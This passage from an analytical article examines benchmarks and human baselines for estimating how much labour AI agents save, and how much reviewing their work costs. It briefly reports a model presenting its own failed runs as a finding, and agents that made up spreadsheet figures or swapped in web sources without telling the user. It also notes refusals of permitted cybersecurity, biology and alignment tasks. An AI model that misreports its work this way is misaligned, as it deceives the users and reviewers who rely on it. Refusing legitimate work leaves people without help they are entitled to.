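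This design includes some of the work that other tests leave out, since the models had to gather context and infer the house style from examples. But 11 tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and they exclude meetings, management and most other parts of a working week.

The staff marked the deliverables against a rubric listing the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would consider a task fit to automate if a model met 100 per cent of the items. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent on average, and that no model could reliably meet the standard. In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none reached the standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

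Meeting 65 per cent of the rubric items does not mean that the models save 65 per cent of the labour, because some items take more work than others. Hong and colleagues note that the models may have met the easier ones. Suppose a ten-hour task has 20 rubric items and the model meets 13 of them, which would have taken an employee three hours. The other seven items still need seven hours, so the model saves at most 30 per cent of the time, and less once someone has checked which items it missed. But if the missing items are a source note and a few labels, an employee may finish the job in ten minutes, and the model could save more than 65 per cent.

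Some failures also undermine items that the model appears to have met. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee who discovers this has to rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, even if the model did everything else well.

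The FutureTech column estimates that about two-thirds of AI deliverables are usable as they stand, which is a different measure from Epoch's 65 per cent. If two out of three deliverables are usable, a company can use those once it has identified them, but if every deliverable meets two-thirds of its requirements, somebody has to work on all of them.

Epoch's selection of tasks also made the models look worse in one respect. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they had kept it as a twelfth task with a full score and equal weight, the average would have risen only from 65 to about 68 per cent, but the headline would have been that AI can do one task in twelve instead of none. Removing solved tasks keeps a benchmark useful for comparing new models, but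 an employer estimating how much work an agent can take over needs to count those tasks too.

### Where the economy is large or where AI is valuable?

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), writing for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, call this a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models earn back their high price. Their benchmark, GDPx, therefore covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and software engineering, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

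SemiAnalysis made the 206 tasks in GDPx with 14 specialist data companies. When GDPx launched in early November, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 per cent. Three weeks later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported scores of 19.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5.5, which is older than all three, had already scored 84.9 per cent on GDPval, counting ties.

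The two benchmarks differ in difficulty and marking as well as in subject. Unlike a GDPval win rate, a GDPx score doesn't compare the model with a human professional. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks so hard that the best models would rarely solve them, which partly explains the low scores. In finance and law, where the default marking gives no credit for partial success, almost every model scored zero at launch. On the launch leaderboard for SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, Fable 5.1 scored 8.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6, although both met 65 per cent of Epoch's rubric items. Epoch's scores would also have been zero under all-or-nothing marking, since Hong and colleagues say an employee's work of that quality would have gone back for revision.

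Refusals also lower some GDPx scores, because safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A security company should count those refusals as failures, but an accountancy firm can ignore them.

Kan and colleagues make a good case for their selection if the purpose is to tell the strongest models apart, since an easy task in a large industry reveals little about them. The selection is less suitable for estimating how much of the economy AI could affect, because it rests on a forecast of where AI will be valuable. If insurers benefit greatly from AI, GDPx will miss it. Sampling by GDP avoids that forecast, but GDPval's published set does not reflect the economy very closely either, because it gives each of its 44 occupations five tasks regardless of how many people work in it or how they divide their time.

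Two researchers who agree on how well an agent does each kind of work can still report different overall scores if their benchmarks mix the tasks differently. Suppose an agent succeeds on 85 per cent of routine reports and 15 per cent of novel designs. It would score 71 per cent on a benchmark with four reports for every design, and 29 per cent on one with four designs for every report. An employer can weight the results for each kind of task by the hours its own staff spend on it, instead of choosing between GDPval's mix and GDPx's.

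### The error in "tasks the agent does reliably"

A company might calculate its savings only for the tasks an agent does reliably. This is sensible if it uses separate trials to choose the tasks and to measure the agent's reliability on them. If it uses the same trials for both, the agent tends to look more reliable than it is, because the chosen tasks include some on which it was lucky. Lijo calls this error the "winner's curse".

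Suppose the agent's true reliability is 0.8 on every task. The company runs ten trials of each and keeps the tasks on which the agent succeeds at least nine times. The probability of exactly nine successes is 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 0.268, and the probability of ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. The company therefore keeps about 38 per cent of the tasks. Their average success rate in the trials is

(0.9 × 0.268 + 1.0 × 0.107) / (0.268 + 0.107) = 0.93

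The company expects the agent to fail 7 per cent of the time, but the agent will fail 20 per cent of the time, the same rate as it would have on the tasks the company rejected. An estimate of review and correction work based on the trial results will therefore allow for little more than a third of the actual failures.

The error is much smaller when the tasks really differ in difficulty. If the agent's reliability is 0.95 on half of the tasks and 0.5 on the other half, the same rule selects almost only tasks from the first half. The agent's success rate on the selected tasks is then 0.96 in the trials, and its true reliability on them is about 0.94. Selection by trial can therefore work well, but the company may not be able to tell from the trial results alone whether it has found easier tasks or the agent was lucky on the ones it selected.

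A benchmark developer who drops the tasks an agent did best on makes the opposite error. If the agent's true reliability is 0.8 on every task and the developer keeps only those with eight or fewer successes in ten trials, the average score on the remaining tasks will be about 0.72. When the developer later retests the same agent on them, the score will rise to about 0.8, which looks like progress although the agent has not changed. In both cases, a fresh set of trials on the selected tasks gives an unbiased estimate.

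## Who are the humans in the comparison, and were they measured fairly?

A maintainer of one of METR's software projects fixed a small fault in 5 minutes, and an outside contractor took 81 minutes to fix it equally well. An agent that fixed it in one minute would be 5 times as fast as the maintainer and 81 times as fast as the contractor.

The human side of a comparison depends on who and how many people the researchers recruit, what they pay them for, how much time and which tools they allow, how well the participants know the setting, and whether anyone times them. Three well-known studies made very different choices. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed programmers to calculate METR's time horizons. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system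 that Microsoft built on existing AI models. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with researchers at planning machine-learning experiments.

| | Software study | Diagnosis study | Research study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Professionals with about 5 years' experience | 21 generalist doctors, median 12 years' experience | 24 researchers who knew the field of their task |
| Time allowed | Paid for up to 8 hours per task | No limit | 120 hours, including 40 hours of computing |
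| AI help | Banned on most tasks | Banned | An AI model wrote the code, but people had to plan and interpret without AI |
| Human figure used | Typical successful attempt | Average of all attempts | Best attempt on each task |

The last row matters most because "better than the human experts" means something different in each study. One compared agents with a typical success, one with an average that includes failures, and one with the winner.

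### Pay, practice and the stopwatch

Kwa and colleagues paid bonuses for completing a task and for finishing it faster than other participants. This encouraged people to work quickly, but they could sometimes earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to another task. Of 558 attempts on the longer tasks, 286 succeeded, and the human times include only those.

Leaving out failures makes people look faster. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, counting them would nearly double the human time per successful result. But Kwa and colleagues think many of the failures came from the pay scheme, boredom or a poor match between person and task. When they calculated a time horizon for the participants as they did for AI models, it was only about 1.5 hours, although people could be paid for 8 hours, and they consider that figure artificially low. An employer's own staff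 can't usually drop a difficult task for a more profitable one, so counting every failure would be unfair to them.

Unfamiliarity with the test, by contrast, makes people look slower. The researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Someone who does the same job every week would skip most of that. Speed ratios for very short tasks are therefore likely to overstate the agent's relative speed, unless people could practise first.

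At least these times were recorded, with video of the screen, whereas the times in GDPval are the experts' own reports. Estimates by people who never do the task can be further off. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software faults, includes estimates of how long an engineer would need to fix each one. When METR had its own participants try four faults estimated at less than 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two faults estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, so the estimates for longer work seem better, though two is a tiny sample. Part of the gap on the short faults is probably because the estimates assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, which METR's participants had not.

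### What a study should report about its baseline

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline, then applied it to each study. They concluded that existing methods are "neither sufficiently rigorous nor sufficiently well-documented" to measure differences between people and AI reliably. This is a position paper and they wrote the standard themselves, so someone with a looser standard might judge the same studies more kindly. Poor documentation is harder to excuse, because readers can't correct for the choice of participants without knowing who took part.

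*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, illustrates what such documentation involves. Under it, developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why. They also have to justify the human figure they report if it is neither the average nor the same statistic they use for the model. These items would be just as useful in a study of accountants.

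Official guidance is less detailed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published in July 2026 on behalf of nine countries and the EU. It advises evaluators to consider a human or AI baseline, depending on their purpose. It says that baselines should be validated and statistically robust, and that they help readers judge whether a score of 10 per cent is good or bad. It doesn't explain how to recruit, pay or time people. It also excludes tests of agents, expert assessments of professional-level work, and studies of how much AI helps its users. Most speed and cost claims come from these kinds of test.

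### Contractors and maintainers

The 5-minute and 81-minute fixes come from a small experiment in METR's software study. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and split one in two, making six tasks. They noted how long the repository's maintainers took and asked outside contractors to try the same tasks. The maintainers then marked the results as they would a colleague's work, from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (usable as is). Times for both groups are available for four of the six tasks.

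| Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's mark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | about 5.5 |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1 | 14 |
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as a gap of 5 to 18 times. The low end is probably too low, because the contractor who took 113 minutes delivered work that still needed changes before anyone could use it. But four issues from one repository are too few to establish a general ratio, and three of them were five-minute jobs, where any time spent getting oriented has a large effect on the ratio. The contractors were skilled but often did not know the tools or techniques used in that project.

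The AI models of the time had similar trouble. One issue required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes, and the models failed at it in about 30 attempts. The contractors' times predicted the models' success rates much better than the maintainers' times did. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a time horizon may therefore correspond to the labour of someone with little knowledge of the project. Current models are far stronger, but the choice of baseline still matters. A contractor's time is a suitable baseline for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, but a company whose own team would do the work could overstate the gain more than tenfold by using it.

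Knowing the project also speeds up checking, but by much less. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to mark an AI model's attempt, and contractors took 8. Suppose an agent fixes the 5-minute fault instantly and correctly, and a person only has to check it. The contractor's time falls from 81 minutes to 8, which is about 10 times faster, while the maintainer's falls from 5 minutes to 3.5, or about 1.4 times faster. These checking times are averages over all the issues, and easy ones were quicker to mark, so both speedups may be somewhat larger. Even so, the person who knows the work best gains much less from the agent.

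The maintainers gained their advantage through earlier work on the project. An agent can be given some of the same knowledge, for example in notes about how the code is organised. A comparison is inconsistent if it counts the time someone spends writing those notes but not the time the maintainers spent learning the project.

### One task, five professionals

An invented example shows how far the ratio can move. Five professionals do the same task to the same standard, and an agent does it in 6 minutes. The fastest professional, who knows the client well, takes 2 hours. The others take 5, 6, 8 and 15 hours, and the slowest is new to this kind of work. Someone using the agent spends 2.5 hours writing the request and checking and correcting the deliverable.

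| Human baseline | Time | Naive ratio | Gain from the assisted workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest person | 2 hours | 20 | 0.8 |
| Median | 6 hours | 60 | 2.4 |
| Mean | 7.2 hours | 72 | 2.9 |
| Person new to the work | 15 hours | 150 | 6.0 |

All four naive ratios look impressive, but they differ by a factor of 7.5 even though the agent is the same. The last column matters more for a decision because one of its figures is below 1, which means the agent adds half an hour if the quickest person would otherwise do the task. The example assumes that everyone takes 150 minutes to check and correct the deliverable. If the quickest person could do it in 60 minutes, the agent would halve their time.

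The number of people in a study also matters, especially if the researchers compare the agent with only the best one. If they had recruited two of these five people at random and used the faster time, the human time would have averaged 4.3 hours and the naive ratio would have been about 43. With three people the best time averages 3.3 hours, and with all five it is 2 hours. Recruiting more people makes the "best human" harder to beat, even though the profession is no faster. A median becomes more precise with more participants but does not tend to rise or fall.

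If an employer would give urgent work to its quickest person and routine work to a trainee, it can average their times, weighted by how often each would do the task. The cost estimate has to use the same people's wages. If the quickest person earns $120 an hour and takes 2 hours, and the median person earns $60 an hour and takes 6, the task costs $240 or $360. The median person takes three times as long but costs only 1.5 times as much.

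### Doctors without books or colleagues

Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a diagnostic exercise. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests, and then commits to a diagnosis. An AI model with access to the full case supplies the answers, and another judges whether the diagnosis is close enough to the published one to lead to largely the same treatment. The cost of each case is the price of the tests plus $300 for each visit to the doctor.

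| | Correct | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, on average | 19.9% | $2,963 | about $14,900 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | about $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 | about $8,400 |

The costs here are medical bills and have little to do with the cost of employing doctors or running computers. Running the model costs about 15 cents per case, which Nori and colleagues treat as negligible. MAI-DxO therefore saved 20 per cent per case by choosing a cheaper set of tests. The last column divides cost by accuracy and leaves out what happens to patients after a wrong diagnosis.

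The study compared doctors working alone with a simulated team. The doctors could not use search engines, AI models or other online medical sources, and they had no colleague to ask, conditions that few of them would meet in practice. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, while the cases came from all over medicine. Even the best doctor got only 41 per cent of the cases right. MAI-DxO uses one AI model to simulate a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who looks for cheaper tests. Its most accurate version combines several such panels.

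Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines because the journal's cases are online and a doctor might have found the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own ability. They recruited generalists because of the range of cases, but acknowledge that a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. They call the doctors' results a first-order approximation and ask whether AI should be compared with an individual physician or with a whole hospital team.

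The ban on searching is easy to defend, but the researchers could have kept it and still given the doctors an offline library of textbooks and guidelines, or let them call a specialist who had not read the case. Pace may also have mattered. The doctors had no time limit, but they were asked to complete as many cases as possible and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. That is not long for a case that a leading journal chose because it was hard.

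If a team of specialists with references diagnosed 60 per cent of cases correctly for the same $2,963 in tests, each correct diagnosis would cost about $4,900, and MAI-DxO's advantage on that measure would fall from about 5 times to 1.6. This calculation leaves out the team's time, which would cost more than one generalist's. The published comparison is more realistic for a remote clinic with a single doctor, although that doctor would have a textbook to consult.

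One mismatch worked against the AI. The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for MAI-DxO cover all 304, and AI systems tended to do better on the recent ones. The results also come from 2025 models. A comparison with today's models would probably favour AI more, but the doctors would need better working conditions in the test before anyone could measure by how much.

### The best of 24 experts

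Jaffe and Sherburn made a much more demanding comparison. They gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The person or model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI model wrote all the code. This was meant to measure judgement about experiments separately from programming skill.

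The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main result is a ratio of computing time:

compute multiplier = computing time the human baseline needs / computing time the model needs, for the same score

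Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert to get equally far. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between problems. The model's figure is an average over up to six runs per problem, while the human figure is the best of about three attempts. The reporting rule in *STREAM (ChemBio)* would require a justification for this difference. The multiplier against a typical expert must be higher than 2.3, which makes the result more convincing evidence that the model is strong, but also makes 2.3 a poor estimate of what a laboratory would gain by replacing a typical expert.

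Some of the winners were probably lucky as well as good, so a laboratory that hired each problem's winner to do a similar problem should expect a somewhat worse result. This is the winner's curse again, except that here it raises the human score.

The cost comparison uses the average expert attempt, while the multiplier uses the best one. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, with salary counted at $119 an hour, which is a ratio of 32. A laboratory that did not know in advance which expert would do best would have to pay for about three attempts, or roughly $27,000, to get the result that the model was compared with. The ratio would then be about 97. If the laboratory paid for only one expert, it should expect a weaker result than the published baseline.

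The test's monitor also made the experts look more expensive than they might be at work. It rejected any experiment whose description was too vague or went into too much detail about the code. The experts had 5.6 experiments rejected per attempt, mostly because they had left something out, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. They had 69 per cent fewer rejections per proposal in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten, so they were evidently still learning to use the system. Rejected experiments used no computing time and did not affect the multiplier, but the experts still had to write and rewrite them at $119 an hour.

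The difference in speed was modest. The median expert worked for 67 hours, and the median run across all the AI models took 48 hours, a ratio of 1.4. Both sides spent much of that time on experiments that run no faster for an AI model than for a person. The 32-fold difference in cost is therefore a very poor guide to how much sooner the research would be finished.

### Should the professionals be using AI too?

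All three studies restricted the humans' use of AI, although many professionals use it every day. In METR's later trial, some developers did not want to do certain tasks without it. Employers may soon find few professionals who work without AI.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. A researcher might have many people do the same writing or coding task with different AI models and compare the results. Unlike a test without users, this can directly measure whether a model is helpful and whether people understand its output. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson want AI that complements workers, but employers might want the results simply because the tests are closer to how the product will be used.

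The Stanford Digital Economy Lab proposes on its project page to record human time and computing costs separately, as Lijo would. Suppose two ways of using AI produce equally good reports. One takes 60 minutes of a person's time and $2 of computing, and the other takes 30 minutes and $20. The second saves half an hour but adds $18 of computing, so it is cheaper if the person's time costs more than $36 an hour.

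Kulveit and colleagues add evidence that a model's score alone can be misleading. In one study they cite, by Bansal and colleagues, making an AI model more accurate could make the team of person and model perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the model would be wrong. In another, by Chen and Chan, people used AI either to draft text or to comment on their own drafts. Comments brought non-experts closer to the experts' level, while AI drafts made the experts' work worse, apparently because the experts stuck too closely to them. The baseline of "a professional with AI" therefore varies with who the professional is and what they use the AI for.

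One of the main arguments for keeping an unaided baseline is that people's results with AI depend on the model, the version, their training and their habits, all of which change quickly. If an agent is 3 times as fast as AI-using professionals one year and 1.5 times as fast the next, the agent may have got worse or the professionals may have got a better assistant. An unaided baseline changes much more slowly, so researchers can use it to follow progress over several years. It also avoids comparing a model largely with itself, which happens when the professional hands most of the task to the same model that runs the agent. The ratio will then be close to 1 however good the model is.

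The Stanford page lists three practical barriers to testing with people: cost, poor reproducibility, and many AI researchers' lack of experience in designing experiments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest running early trials with AI models that imitate users, but expect the models to miss much of people's fatigue, emotions and bias.

Researchers who want an unaided baseline also have to make sure that participants don't use AI, which is becoming harder. METR recorded participants' screens and threw out attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools. On its longest research tasks, however, it allowed AI, and Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores. Researchers who pay people to work at home and trust them not to use AI may unknowingly be measuring professionals who do. Those professionals would probably finish faster than people who followed the rules, which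 would make the agent look less impressive.

An employer can often measure both baselines on a small scale, and the difference between them is useful. Suppose a task takes 6 hours without AI, 4 hours with the assistant that staff already use, and 3 hours of human time with a new agent. The agent halves the time the task takes without AI, but buying it saves only 1 hour per task, because the existing assistant already saves the other 2. The purchase decision should rest on that 1 hour. The 6-hour figure is relevant to other questions, such as how much the firm has gained from AI altogether.

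Current practice can also be slower than working without AI. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the few freelancers who gave whole tasks to AI took 17.7 per cent longer. At that rate the 6-hour task would take about 7 hours, and the new agent would appear to save 4 hours instead of 3. But the firm could save one of those hours for free by asking its staff to stop using their present assistant for whole tasks, and it would only discover this if it had timed someone working without AI.

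## What does it cost to check and correct an agent's work?

In the example with five professionals, the agent ran for 6 minutes, while the person using it spent 150 minutes writing the request and checking and correcting its work. The table, in which all figures are invented, divides those 150 minutes into steps and adds the time other people lose to errors nobody caught.

| Step | How often and how long | Average per task |
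|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | Every task, 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Waiting | Every task, 6 minutes, while the user does other work | 0 |
| Checking | Every task, 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Repairing | One task in three, 90 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Redoing by hand | One task in nine, 360 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Errors passed on | One task in 50, 600 minutes of other people's time | 12 minutes |

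The review cost covers checking, and the correction cost covers repairing and redoing. An escaped error is one still in the deliverable when someone uses it. The median professional needs 360 minutes by hand, so the assisted workflow is 2.4 times as fast counting only the user's time, and 2.2 times as fast counting the other people's 12 minutes too.

A second user sends every deliverable off unread. This user spends 20 minutes per task, which is 18 times as fast as working by hand. But nearly half of the deliverables have a fault, and each fault takes up 600 minutes of other people's time, which averages about 279 minutes per task. The total is 299 minutes per task instead of 162. A manager who looks only at each worker's own time would conclude that the second user gets far more out of the agent.

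Skipping the check can save time overall, as it would for the second user if a fault took up less than about 290 minutes of other people's time. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong, how long an error takes to find, and how much harm it does if nobody finds it.

### A model of checking

Lijo offers a mathematical model of this choice. It is one author's model, though the mathematics comes from naval search theory of the 1940s. It assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

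1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With a κ of 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63 per cent of errors in 5 minutes, 86 per cent in 10 and 98 per cent in 20. Each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and costs 600 minutes if it escapes, so finding it saves 590 minutes. When a share q of drafts is wrong, the first minute of checking has a chance of roughly q/5 of finding an error, and saves 590 × q/5 minutes on average. That is worth more than the minute it takes only if q is above

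q₀ = κ / (cost of an escaped error − cost of a repair) = 5 / 590 ≈ 0.85 per cent

Below this threshold, it is cheaper to use the drafts unread. Above it, the reviewer should keep going until only 0.85 per cent of drafts still have an error that nobody has found. After V minutes that share is q × e^(−V/κ), so the best checking time is

V = κ × ln(q / q₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The next table applies the formulas to several error rates. The last column adds checking, repairs and the expected cost of escaped errors.

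| Drafts with an error | Checking time | Errors that escape | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 25.8 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% | 11.6 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3.0 minutes |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% | 0.6 minutes |

A company that replaces a model that is wrong 30 per cent of the time with one that is wrong 3 per cent of the time saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft. Its clients still receive as many errors as before, because reviewers check the better model's work less. Clients receive fewer errors only when the model's error rate drops below 0.85 per cent and checking is no longer worthwhile.

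Making errors easier to find reduces both checking time and the number of errors that escape. If links to the sources cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves to 0.42 per cent, and so does the share of errors that escape. At a 10 per cent error rate, checking time also falls from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes. Halving the model's error rate to 5 per cent instead would save only 3.5 minutes and leave the number of escaped errors unchanged.

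All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. A reviewer who thinks it is 1 per cent when it is 10 per cent will check for less than a minute. That saves about 12 minutes of checking but loses 33.5 minutes overall, because 8.5 per cent of drafts now go out with an error. A reviewer who thinks the error rate is ten times higher than it is wastes only 7 minutes.

The exact numbers depend on the shape of the search curve. Lijo tried other curves and found that checking time no longer followed the logarithm and the share of escaped errors drifted. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, slightly more errors escape with better AI models. The finding that too much trust makes work faster and worse does not depend on the curve. The model of checking also leaves out false alarms, and real drafts often have several errors that take different amounts of time to find.

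### Reviewers that believed a false error rate

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, where an experimenter can set the error rate and decide what to tell the reviewer about it. The drafts were short briefs with nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports, and some contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes.

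In the main test, 12 of the 40 drafts (30 per cent) were wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave it as 3 per cent, the reviewer looked nothing up for 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes through missed errors.

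The reviewer's arithmetic was correct. All nine lookups would take 27 minutes and, at a 3 per cent error rate, prevent an expected loss of only 18 minutes. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed a mistake, so it missed errors only when it looked up no such line. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3 per cent figure unverified and then checked nothing.

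This supports the prediction about misplaced trust, but not the gradual checking that the formula recommends. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96 per cent of reviews, and it switched between the two at an error rate between 2 and 5 per cent. The experiment also effectively left untested the prediction that a better model leaves escaped errors unchanged, because nine lookups were enough to find every planted error. Lijo tested one reviewer model on one kind of brief, with the costs written into its instructions. Human reviewers rarely know these costs so precisely, and they get tired and bored.

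### Errors that look like finished work

A reviewer can easily confirm a planted wrong figure after looking at the right line, but agents can also make errors that are harder to find. Wang and colleagues compared agents with freelancers. The agents were much faster and cheaper, but some of their work contained invented data. One agent could not extract the amounts from scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another could not read the company reports that the user had supplied, so it searched the web for replacements.

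A reader who checks only whether such a spreadsheet looks reasonable will probably accept it. To find the error, someone has to compare every amount with the bills, which may take nearly as long as typing them in. In the checking model, this means κ is large, and the agent saves little even if it produces the spreadsheet instantly.

By a rough calculation, checking and redoing an agent's work could reduce a cost saving of 90 per cent to 23 per cent. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task, and the more expensive version of the open-source agent cost $2.39, or 90.4 per cent less. If checking costs 27 per cent of the human price, in line with review's share of the time in GDPval, that adds $6.69. If a person then has to redo 40 per cent of the tasks, that adds another $9.92, bringing the total to $19.00. The 27 and 40 per cent figures do not come from Wang and colleagues, who did not estimate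 the cost of review but do say that human oversight may still be necessary.

They also tried dividing a task between a person and an agent. The agent, Manus, had failed a data-analysis task because it could not navigate to the right files. When a person gathered the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7 per cent less time than the person needed alone. This is a single demonstration with a 2025 agent, but it suggests that correcting an agent's work takes less time when a person steps in where the agent fails instead of redoing the whole task.

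### What happened when METR timed developers

METR's 2025 developer trial, which found that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, measured more of these steps than most studies do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In both cases, the developers reported their time up to the finished code, including any changes they made after a colleague's review.

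The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they took 119 minutes with it and thought they had taken about 80. Outside experts were wrong too, with economists predicting a 39 per cent saving and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

Screen recordings of 74 tasks show some of the reasons why work took longer with AI. Developers using AI spent 9 per cent of their time (about 11 of the 119 minutes) reviewing and cleaning up its output, and 4 per cent (about 5 minutes) waiting for it. They also had to write prompts, and their screens were idle for longer. Together, these added more time than the developers saved on writing code and looking things up. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes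 to its code.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. Lijo reproduced the 19 per cent figure from METR's public data, but got 24 per cent when comparing total hours instead of typical tasks. With a method better suited to small groups, the margin of error just includes no effect. Developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after a colleague's review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they could not, but that difference could also be due to chance. The true share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3 to 82 per cent.

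Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. The projects were large and old with strict standards, and the developers knew them so well that they had little to learn from an AI model. The tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, are now far out of date. The gap between how fast the developers believed they worked and their measured time may stay relevant longer, because many claims about savings rest on what users report.

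METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI. The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less time, with a margin of error from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both results are compatible with no effect, but the true time saving is probably larger than these estimates.

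The reason is that 30 to 50 per cent of the developers kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out even a few such tasks can greatly change the result. If a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it, the nine alone show no saving. All ten together take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47 per cent.

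Other problems made the estimate less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The quality of some developers' work also differed depending on whether they could use AI.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can automate part of the review by running tests on the code. METR examined how much work remains after an agent's code passes them.

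In the first study, METR (2025) gave 18 tasks from two of the projects in the developer trial to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 38 per cent of its attempts passed the tests the original human developers had written. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's code changes, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to add to the project. The changes lacked documentation, included too few tests or broke the project's style rules.

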